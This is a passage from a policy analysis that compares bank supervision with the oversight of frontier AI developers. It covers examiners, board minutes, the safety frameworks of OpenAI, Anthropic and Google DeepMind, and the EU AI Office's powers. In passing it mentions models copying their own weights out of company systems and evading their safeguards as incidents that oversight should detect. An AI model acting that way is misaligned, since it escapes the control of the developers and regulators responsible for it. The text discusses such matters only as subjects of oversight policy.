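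Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a case closer to a loss of access. In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff did not move with it, and examinations fell sharply while the rules stayed the same. The associations in those states then grew faster, took more risk in property lending and failed more often than comparable ones elsewhere. These were small lenders in a badly run industry, but the episode is good evidence that examinations limited risk-taking in ways the written rules alone could not.

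Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) estimated that supervision significantly lowers risk, and that shifting staff towards the largest banks after 2008 raised average risk across all banks. Granja and Leuz (2024) studied lenders that moved to stricter supervisors after Congress abolished their regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. These lenders then made more loans to small businesses, apparently because the new supervisors had corrected poor management.

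Tarullo accepts that this research, overall, suggests supervision has made banks safer. But he argues that an average improvement does not show that supervisors can catch a serious weakness in a bank that complies with the rules. Closer supervision might reduce ordinary loan losses at a hundred banks and still miss a weakness like SVB's.

### Capture

A supervisor who spends years with one company may begin to favour its interests over the public's, a problem economists call regulatory capture. One supposed cause is the revolving door, in which supervisors go easy on banks that might later hire them. Another is that supervisors who meet bankers every day may come to share their assumptions and prefer to avoid unpleasant arguments.

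In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim described a culture in which staff deferred to banks, feared contradicting their superiors, and sought agreement so persistently that it weakened their conclusions. He recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them to do so.

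The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in October 2011 for the team that supervised the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and dismissed her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released extracts in September 2014. In one, the team's leader called a Goldman transaction with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady", yet the team raised its concerns with Goldman only gently. Segarra also said her superiors pressed her to change her conclusion that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest.

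The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations, and a federal court dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 without deciding whether her account was right. Recordings chosen by one dissatisfied employee are weak evidence about an institution, but these carry more weight because Beim had described the same deference and fear of dissent two years before she arrived. In both accounts, supervisors had the access they needed but struggled to turn one examiner's concern into a position the New York Fed would defend to the bank.

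The evidence for the revolving door is weaker. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of US banking regulators through published CVs and found that more of them left for banks when enforcement was intense. If supervisors were trading leniency for jobs, more should leave when enforcement is light. The paper suggests that banks hire former supervisors for their knowledge of the rules, which is most useful when regulators are strict. Tarullo adds that banks probably want rigorous employees more than agreeable ones. Neither argument rules out individual cases, and neither applies to the social kind of capture, which can happen without a job offer.

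**Remedies.** Most remedies try to limit how close any one supervisor gets to a bank. To this end, the New York Fed limits assignments to five years and decided to move teams out of banks' buildings. Since 2004, Congress has barred senior examiners, for a year after they leave the agency, from working for a bank they recently supervised. In his proposal for supervising AI developers, Wills lists several more remedies from banking, including overlapping agencies, reviews by outside bodies and an official devil's advocate. He also recommends more horizontal examinations, which the Fed now allows only as an exception.

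Outside review has mostly come too late to protect the bank in question. Inspectors general begin their reviews after a bank has failed, and Beim's review came after the crisis. After SVB failed, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended an earlier check in the form of a clear procedure for deciding when supervisors should escalate a concern. Tarullo supports a version with named officials and deadlines, because a later reviewer could then see who had declined to act.

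### Is bank supervision fit for purpose?

Tarullo concludes that supervision is usually fairly effective but prone to "periodic, sometimes spectacular, failure", even under leaders who want it to be rigorous. He argues that banks need supervisors as well as rules because nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, the way an environmental agency can measure chimney emissions. Regulators therefore set requirements for things they can measure, such as capital, and banks find ways to meet those requirements while taking more risk than regulators intended.

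In one of his examples, access worked as intended. International rules once required no capital against credit lines (promises to lend on demand) of up to a year, so banks wrote many that lasted just under a year. The public could not see this from the banks' accounts, and no rule would have exposed it, but two supervisors at the New York Fed could see it and reported it.

Several pressures hinder that kind of discovery. In good times almost nobody lobbies for stricter supervision, because borrowers want credit and insured depositors feel safe. In 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties attacked it as a threat to growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many with heavy losses on such loans. Banks have also become harder to supervise. The combined assets of the five largest US banking groups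 rose from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, and much of their business moved into complex trading that an examiner trained on ordinary loans may not understand.

Tarullo especially emphasizes examiners' career incentives within the agency. Senior officials cannot watch what each examiner does, so they issue lists of priorities. An examiner who works through the list is safe from criticism, whereas one who spends weeks on an unlisted worry may annoy superiors and find nothing. If superiors overrule an examiner and the bank finds out, it may stop listening to that examiner. When Tarullo asked many supervisors whether they feared blame for a future bank failure, they generally answered that failure was unlikely and distant, but that ignoring the agency's priorities would have immediate consequences for them. The lists can also lead examiners to pester banks about trivial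 matters, so a bank may have good reason to complain of excessive supervision while a real danger goes unnoticed.

Banks can also complain to an agency's leaders or to Congress when an examiner asks too much, but nobody outside learns when an examiner asks too little. Agency leaders can therefore relax supervision without openly changing a rule, which Tarullo calls "stealth deregulation". He thinks the current leaders are badly misguided to confine examiners to material financial risks, though he grants that some of the banks' complaints about process were fair. Under the Fed's revised ratings, a large bank can count as well managed even if supervisors rate its governance and controls deficient. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of a formerly independent agency at will. Tarullo expects the ruling to apply to the FDIC and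 the OCC, exposing their supervisors to more pressure from politicians who want lending to grow before the next election.

Barr was more optimistic in his review of SVB. He treated the failure as a reason to make supervision faster and more forceful, not as evidence that it cannot work. Defenders of supervision can add that the public record is biased against supervisors. Nobody publishes a report when an examiner persuades a bank to drop a dangerous product, and a decision that looked reasonable at the time looks foolish once the bank has failed. Tarullo concedes both points. He also opposes replacing supervision with much higher capital requirements, which he thinks would sharply reduce credit or push lending to less regulated firms.

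Tarullo answers the optimists that the Fed has tried to reform itself before. Much of the criticism in the 2023 reviews had already appeared in the Fed's own internal reviews after the financial crisis. The Fed did build a better-staffed system for the eight most important US banks, with committees where supervisors can raise tentative concerns without risking their reputations. He thinks this system is better placed to find new dangers, but extending it to thousands of other banks would take far more skilled staff than the agencies have. He suggests that the agencies experiment with an AI model that would search confidential and public data for weaknesses and put them on examiners' agendas. Career worries would not keep such a model from raising a concern, and examiners would have to record what they did about each warning.

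## What would board papers and meetings with directors show at an AI company?

Board papers would show an official which warnings reached an AI company's directors and how the directors responded. They would show much less about the decision to release a model or use it internally, because executives usually make that decision. To understand it, an official would also need the records of committees below the board and private meetings with directors who are not company employees.

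### What examiners look for in minutes

According to the OCC's *Corporate and Risk Governance*, a handbook for US examiners, a bank's board minutes should list who attended, how each director voted and what the board discussed on the main agenda items, including anything it meant to return to. They need not be a transcript, but they should show that the directors knew the relevant facts, deliberated carefully and offered "credible challenge when necessary". The bank should also keep everything it distributed to the board.

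An examiner with all this can compare documents to distinguish between failures that call for different remedies. Suppose the risk team warned in a memo that a model's safeguards might not be enough. If the board's briefing described the same safeguards as "under review", someone between the risk team and the board softened the warning. If the briefing repeated the warning but the minutes contain no question about it, the directors were told and apparently did nothing.

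The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* describes how a good board behaves at US holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. Its directors tell management what information they want, and send it back if it is poor. They help set the agenda, speak to staff below the chief executive's direct reports and review whistleblower reports. They also step in if business heads put undue pressure on risk staff or auditors. An examiner can check much of this in the board's records, for instance by looking at who put an item on the agenda and whether it came back at a later meeting.

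In 2015, European supervisors reviewed the boards of 113 banks. They read board papers and minutes, met senior risk and control staff, and observed one or two meetings. The ECB's *SSM supervisory statement on governance and risk appetite* (2016) reported that boards in a majority of the banks needed to get better at challenging executives. Some directors received their papers too late to read them properly, and some boards let one person or a small group dominate the debate. Minutes of board committees often lacked detail. Each bank received a letter with specific recommendations.

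The ECB later set out its expectations in its *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024), which praised minutes that showed the different views in the room and what kind of challenge non-executive directors raised. The draft attracted more than 1,000 comments and never took effect. Elderson (2026), in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, announced that a non-binding report on good practices would replace it in early 2027. Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, still says bad governance is often the earliest and most reliable sign that a bank is heading for trouble.

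American regulators are less convinced of the value of board minutes. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) confirms its shift away from documentation, so an American examiner might pass over thin minutes that a European colleague would treat as a warning. AI regulators would have to choose between these views, and the European one suits them better. A bank's losses eventually appear in its accounts, but if an AI developer's directors never discuss a dangerous model, there may be no comparable figure to alert anyone.

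### Meetings with directors

Minutes are the company's own account, so supervisors also talk to the people who were there. The OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* tells the examiner in charge to meet the board, or a committee that includes outside directors, at least once in each supervisory cycle, after the directors have read the examination report. It encourages examiners who normally meet only a committee to meet the full board occasionally.

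Examiners usually raise a problem with management before they take it to the board. The OCC allows an exception when a subject is "best approached confidentially with the board". The obvious example is a concern about the chief executive, whom only the board can remove.

Meetings with directors are more useful if some directors have a duty to know about risk. Following the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, the ECB expects large banks to have separate risk and audit committees. The chair of each should not also chair the board or any other committee. A supervisor can then ask at least two people outside management what they were told.

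European supervisors occasionally also sit in on board meetings. In 2016 Danièle Nouy, then the ECB's top supervisor, said they might attend all or part of a meeting to observe or to present specific concerns (Reuters, *ECB supervisors to attend some bank board meetings to raise concerns*, 2016). The correspondence in *ECB Attendance at Bank Board Meetings* (Kohl, 2023) shows that the practice has remained informal. Frederik Kohl asked the ECB for a list of every board meeting its staff had attended since 2015. The ECB replied that its staff attended only occasionally, case by case, and that it kept no central register. Kohl called the practice controversial and said bank lobbyists and the financial press had taken an interest in it.

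Without a register, outsiders can hardly test whether observers learn much. Observers may also change how directors behave in the meeting. The ECB warned in its draft guide that non-executive directors may speak less freely if the chief executive sits through whole committee meetings, and an official at the table could easily have the same effect. A private conversation with the chair of the risk committee is probably a better use of a supervisor's time.

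### Who decides at three AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that names the people who judge whether a model is safe enough. In all three, people below board level do most of this judging.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, teams write reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

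The committee's position strengthened in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised itself into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The committee belongs to the foundation and, under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined the foundation's board but not the corporation's, whose meetings he may attend as an observer. A supervisor would therefore need the papers of both boards, and a law that mentioned only the corporation's board could miss the committee.

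In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide together whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The officer must also tell the board promptly about any breach of the policy that poses a material risk of catastrophe. Each of these steps should produce a dated document. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and made its periodic Risk Reports central to it, so a supervisor might first request the copy of the latest report that went to directors and any written replies from them.

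Supervisors should also ask whether the officer is independent. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was already its chief science officer. A bank supervisor would normally object to this because it put one person in both the first and the second of the three lines. Anthropic could answer that few people understand the models well enough to judge them, and that a co-founder is harder to overrule than a hired risk officer.

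Most banks have no equivalent of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect directors, eventually a majority of them. The company must also give the trustees notice of certain major actions, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who wrote about the trust's design in 2023. But the trust is legally separate from the board, so an official entitled only to "board papers" might never see its correspondence, which might show why the trustees appointed or removed a director.

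Google DeepMind is part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council approve responses to dangerous capabilities. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The councils are part of management, so their minutes are not board papers in the usual sense, though they may be the best record of a decision.

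Alphabet's directors oversee search, advertising and cloud computing as well as AI. In 2024 the investment firm Trillium Asset Management asked shareholders to add AI oversight to the charter of the board's audit and compliance committee. The board opposed the proposal and it failed. Directors can still discuss AI, but a supervisor who started with Alphabet's board minutes might find only a paragraph on a model that an internal council had debated for weeks.

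None of the three frameworks requires a board vote before internal deployment. If engineers begin using a model the week after a quarterly board meeting, they may use it for nearly three months before directors next meet, and even then management may not mention it. There may therefore be no board-level record of the deployment. A supervisor could learn something from that absence, but only if other records showed when the engineers had started.

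### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring him back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, and some later described what they believed management had kept from them.

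Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave her account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board had learned on Twitter of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. She also said that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes.

The journalist Keach Hagey added details in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. In late 2022 Altman told directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. A director heard about the test from an employee in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting.

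A supervisor with access to internal records could have checked each of these claims.

| What directors said they did not know | Records to compare |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT | The launch approval, and board agendas and briefings from autumn 2022 |
| That Altman owned the Startup Fund | The fund's legal documents, and his declarations of interests to the board |
| That the joint safety board had approved one GPT-4 feature out of three | The joint board's decisions, and the OpenAI board's briefing and minutes |
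| That Microsoft had run a test in India without approval | The joint board's list of approved tests, and records of where the model was running |

In every row of the table, the board papers would have either left out the problem or reassured the directors about it, and the evidence of it would have been somewhere else. A supervisor who read only the minutes would have learned what the directors believed, but not the evidence that they were wrong. The OCC's examiners were in much the same position at JPMorgan.

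OpenAI's later leadership disputes much of the directors' account. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a special committee of the new board. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also said that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, wrote in *The Economist* that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. On that view, management had no particular reason to brief directors. OpenAI said Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and gave him no financial interest in it.

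OpenAI never published the full WilmerHale report, so the public cannot check these accounts against the documents. A supervisor could have done so in 2022 or early 2023, when the issues were a missing approval and an undeclared interest. The directors had no such outside help, and by the time they acted, they were relying partly on a 52-page memo by Ilya Sutskever, a fellow director and OpenAI's chief scientist. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever testified that he had sent the memo to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and that much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

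The memo shows the risk of relying on documents. Some of the most important evidence at OpenAI was deliberately put in a form that would disappear, so a request for board papers might have missed it. A supervisor who met the independent directors regularly would have had a better chance of hearing about it. It is less certain what the supervisor could have done next, because the directors already had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and he was reinstated after they used it.

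### The quarterly report to directors in California

California has since given directors one source of information that management cannot easily block. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to let employees who work on certain severe risks report concerns anonymously inside the company. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's frontier AI law. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

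The Federal Reserve expects much the same of a large bank's directors, who should review whistleblower reports as part of holding management to account. The Californian rule makes it a legal duty, so each quarter there should be a dated document with a list of recipients. Directors who had received it could not later claim that nobody told them. A supervisor could ask for the document, see what employees feared and check the next minutes for any sign that directors discussed it.

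The rule does not require the company to send the quarterly report to the state, which would need some other power to obtain it. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another team who notices something alarming has no guaranteed way to report it. Quarterly reporting is also slow compared with the pace of AI development. If an employee reports a danger in the first week of January, the directors may not see it until the end of March, unless the company moves faster than the law requires.

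### What securities filings add

A company that sells shares to the public must publish information that private companies can keep to themselves. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to describe the main risks to their business every year, and to explain in the papers for their shareholder meetings how the board oversees risk. A company preparing its first public offering files a registration statement, which includes its charter, its major contracts and details of its directors. The directors sign this statement and can be liable to investors if it is materially false.

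This liability makes filings more dependable than a blog post for an outside reader. Filings can also reveal facts about control that a company has not advertised. In 2024, for example, the news site Axios learned from an SEC filing that Altman no longer controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund.

A company includes a risk in its filing if a reasonable investor would care about it. If a model could help someone build a weapon, the filing therefore covers the danger to the company, such as a possible lawsuit, new regulation or a damaged reputation, rather than the danger to the public. Lawyers also tend to list every risk they can think of, because companies don't get sued over unnecessary warnings. A reader learns that the company's AI "may" cause harm, but cannot tell whether its risk staff consider this remote or likely.

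Filings would be most useful to a supervisor who could compare them with the company's private papers. If a company tells investors that its board oversees AI safety closely, the board's agendas should show how many hours it spent on the subject. An investor can't make that comparison without going to court.

### Do outside readers spoil the minutes?

The main objection to supervisory access is that directors and company secretaries will write for the supervisor. They will record that a discussion took place but leave out the disagreement, and the frank conversation will move to a phone call beforehand. The supervisor will learn less from the minutes, and the company will lose an honest record that might have been useful to its directors.

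Supervisory access may make board minutes less candid. Mondaq's *Well Crafted Corporate Minutes* advises banks that minutes can be an important protection for the board during the regulatory process, which is unlikely to encourage candour. The thin committee minutes that the ECB found in 2015 also came from banks that already had supervisors, though the review does not show whether caution or carelessness was the cause.

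Better evidence comes from the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee. For years its staff taped meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members believed the tapes were erased afterwards. In 1993 it emerged that transcripts existed, and the Fed agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers could then compare what members said before and after they knew their words would be published. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) also found more conformity among less experienced members, but found that those members came better prepared and brought more data into the discussion. They judged that, on balance, publication had improved deliberation.

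The Fed's members were worried about the public reading their words, whereas a bank's supervisor must keep board papers confidential. But a supervisor reads the papers within weeks and can impose consequences. Although the study shows that both effects are real, we cannot predict from it which would be stronger on an AI company's board.

Company law gives directors reasons to write more down. Many large US companies, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's corporations, are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can ask to inspect board records before deciding whether to sue. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court considered a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received repeated warnings of contamination, but the board's minutes showed no regular discussion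 of food safety. The court treated this absence as grounds to let the lawsuit proceed, so leaving risks out of the minutes can also expose directors to legal action. The same court ruled that year, in a case about the software company Palantir, that a company that conducts its formal business by email may have to hand over the emails, but usually doesn't have to if it keeps proper minutes.

Individual directors have their own reason to want accurate minutes. The OCC notes that at federal savings associations with shareholders, a director who attends a meeting counts as having agreed to its decisions unless the minutes record a dissent or abstention, or the director files a written dissent. A director who objected to releasing a model would want the same protection, whatever the company secretary preferred.

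None of this guarantees that minutes are candid, because directors can satisfy a court by recording that they asked questions, without recording what worried them. A supervisor should therefore put less weight on the minutes than on the papers directors received before the meeting. Risk staff write those papers to persuade directors of something, before anybody knows how the meeting will go, and a company that removes the substance from them leaves its own directors uninformed. The OCC expects directors to have a chance to amend draft minutes before approving them, so an examiner can also ask for the first draft.

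## What must developers give the EU's AI Office, and what can it demand?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess their models' risks. Most have also promised to send the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these developers. The Commission can demand any further information it needs to check compliance, and can test the models itself with as much access as the developer's own staff have. It has no express power to interview a developer's employees or enter its offices. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models that a developer has not yet released.

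### Which models count

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has rules for all general-purpose AI models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the main provision, includes the Act's definition of the term. A systemic risk is specific to the most powerful general-purpose models and can spread at scale as other companies build on them. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

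The Act uses computation as a proxy for such a risk because officials cannot measure the risk directly. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model that used less computation. Developers reserve computing power well before a large training run, so the AI Office may first learn of a new model from this notice.

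Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Only the incident reports have to go to the AI Office without a request. By law, a developer can keep its risk assessment in its own files until the Commission requests it, but most large developers have signed a voluntary code under which they send it anyway.

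### What signatories send unprompted

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice at the Commission's invitation, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it promises to send the AI Office several documents by fixed deadlines.

| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
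| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company confirming it, which must happen at least two weeks before the model's release |
| Model Report | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of the company confirming the update, and usually every six months for its most capable models |
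| First report of a serious incident | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Later incident reports | At least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that |

The safety framework covers all of the company's models. It defines levels of risk, the safeguards each level requires, and the points during development when staff will run quick evaluations. It must also include an estimate of when the company will build a model that reaches the next level, which could give officials some time to prepare.

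The Model Report covers one model and comes closest to an internal risk assessment. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the developer must provide the report before placing the model on the market. The report must explain in detail why the developer considers the risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are, and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. It must also describe how the developer decided to go ahead, whether any outsider influenced the decision, and how the developer has used the model, including to develop or check other models.

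Some of the required contents help officials check the company's reasoning. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen examples of what the testers entered and what the model produced. It must also state how much time, computing power and access the testers had, so that officials can tell whether a reassuring result came from a thorough test. It must attach or link to any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as its confidentiality agreements allow.

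**Redactions.** Under the code, the AI Office receives the framework and the Model Report unredacted, except for passages of the Model Report that national security laws require the company to withhold. The company has to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove commercially sensitive material from the summaries, along with anything that would weaken its safeguards. Anthropic gave similar reasons for withholding safety information from the public, but neither reason would justify withholding it from the AI Office.

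**Updates.** A signatory must revise the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. If the reason is a change it is making to the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A signatory can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, or if it will release a more capable one within a month.

The Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents, which MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* describes as a way to make reports more consistent. Reporting deadlines run from the day the company learns its model was involved. The definition of a serious cybersecurity breach includes a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company's systems.

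The company writes these documents itself, so they are at step 2 of the five-step scale. A risk team's memo warning of weak safeguards might influence a paragraph of the Model Report, but the company doesn't have to attach the memo. The AI Office also receives the report only after the company has decided to release the model. The Office does not approve releases and doesn't have to reply to the report.

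### Risk responsibilities inside the company

Signatories to the code must assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company and describe in their safety framework how they have done so. The code divides these responsibilities much as the three lines model does.

The code describes one way to meet this commitment that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient, though companies can choose others. A board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, oversees systemic risk. The heads of research or product are responsible for the risks that arise from their work. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not also run research or product development. An internal audit head or someone similar provides assurance. Anthropic's 2024 decision to make its chief science officer responsible for its safety policy would not have fitted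 this arrangement, so the company would have had to justify it in some other way.

The code also requires a healthy risk culture. Its examples include anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns, and a promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The AI Office learns from all this who is supposed to tell the board about a danger, but the code does not require the company to send the briefings or minutes that would show whether anyone did.

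### Who has signed

The list of signatories to the code that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were also missing from the list. In guidance issued before its enforcement powers began, the Commission said that most of the relevant developers had signed the code and were implementing it.

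A company that has not signed the code has the same duties under Article 55. Until the EU adopts technical standards, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code and explain the differences. The Commission also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about it. Meta may therefore have to answer more questions than it would have as a signatory, but it can leave many of them until the Commission asks.

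Signing the code of practice gives a developer limited legal protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, but it can still fine a signatory.

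### What the Commission can compel

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the Commission can first request information, then test the model if necessary, and finally require changes.

*Article 91* of the Act, in the European Commission's current text, lets the Commission request the documentation that a developer must keep under the Act, or "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission must state the purpose of its request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. The developer must answer, and can face a fine for an incomplete or misleading reply. Signatories have also agreed to keep detailed records of their evaluations, safeguards and key decisions for ten years, so these records should exist if the Commission requests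 them.

This is step 3. If the Act covered the model and the AI Office knew about the risk team's memo, the Office could very probably obtain it. The memo would show whether the company had really assessed the risk or had ignored what its own specialists found. But Article 91 gives the Office nothing like a US bank examiner's authority over "all the affairs" of a bank. Each request needs a link to a duty under the Act, and officials have to think of making it. The Office's whistleblower tool may help, because an employee can tell officials which document to ask for.

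**Model evaluations.** If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from its Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

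The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, added detailed rules. The Commission can require access to the model's source code, its weights and the computers it runs on, and can ask to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it is working. The access may include everything the company's own employees can access. Officials can also order the company to switch off logging of their activity, so that its staff do not learn which tests the Commission favours.

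For the model itself, this access is close to step 5. But it lasts only as long as the evaluation and does not cover the people and procedures around the model. An official could discover that a model evades its safeguards without learning whether the risk team had warned of it.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider any contracts they had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months, as well as any shared staff, management or funding. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI might therefore count against Apollo as a tester of OpenAI's models. The people who know a company's systems best will often have learned about them by working with the company.

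**Corrective measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can require new safeguards only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Article 93 also lets it order compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as technical documentation and copyright, but not with Article 55.

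At least before the recent American changes, a bank examiner who read an alarming internal memo could issue a finding that required management to fix the weakness. The AI Office would first have to test the model, negotiate a commitment or begin working towards a fine. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it has initial evidence of an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

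**Fines.** Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, gives false or incomplete information, refuses access to a model or ignores a corrective measure.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to respond in no more than 50 pages. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's evidence unredacted, but its own employees see versions without other companies' secrets. The Commission has five years from an infringement to act, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

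### Interviews, premises and board papers

The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models contain no power to interview staff or enter premises. The AI Office may invite a developer to a "structured dialogue" about its internal testing and safeguards. Officials can ask probing questions there, but the company decides whom to send and how much to explain.

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers in July 2026, but only over certain AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. The new Article 75a applies mainly where the same company or group made both the model and the system, as with a chatbot that runs on its owner's model. In such cases officials can enter premises in the EU, examine and copy books and data, seal rooms, and ask staff for explanations and record the answers. They can do this on their own initiative, before they open a formal investigation.

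These powers are nearly the same as those the European Central Bank has over banks, but they do not cover a developer's duties under Article 55. An inspection has to concern the chatbot's compliance with the rules for AI systems, and many of the strictest rules do not apply until December 2027 or later. During an inspection, officials might find a paper about the underlying model. The Omnibus allows them to use what they collect "only for the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the AI Act as a whole, so they could arguably use the paper in a case about the model. The developer would probably object that the Commission was getting around the limits of Article 91.

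Geography also limits access. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, all outside the EU. An inspector in Dublin might find sales staff and lawyers but few of the people who test models.

The Act does not mention board papers. The Commission could request them under Article 91 if it needed them to check compliance, for example if a company cited its board's oversight as proof that it managed risk properly. The Commission would find it harder to justify requesting every board paper from the past year, as bank supervisors routinely do. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice protects a company's correspondence with independent lawyers but not with its in-house lawyers. The court has not yet decided whether the same applies under the AI Act.

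| Channel | What officials see | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Documents sent under the code | The company's own account, almost always unredacted | 2 |
| Structured dialogue | What the company chooses to explain | 2 |
| Information request, Article 91 | Documents and answers needed to check compliance, possibly including board papers | 3 |
| Model evaluation, Article 92 | The model, with up to an employee's access | 5 for the model, but no access to papers or staff |
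| Inspection, Article 75a | Records and staff explanations at EU premises | 4, but only for certain AI systems |

### Does the Act cover unreleased models?

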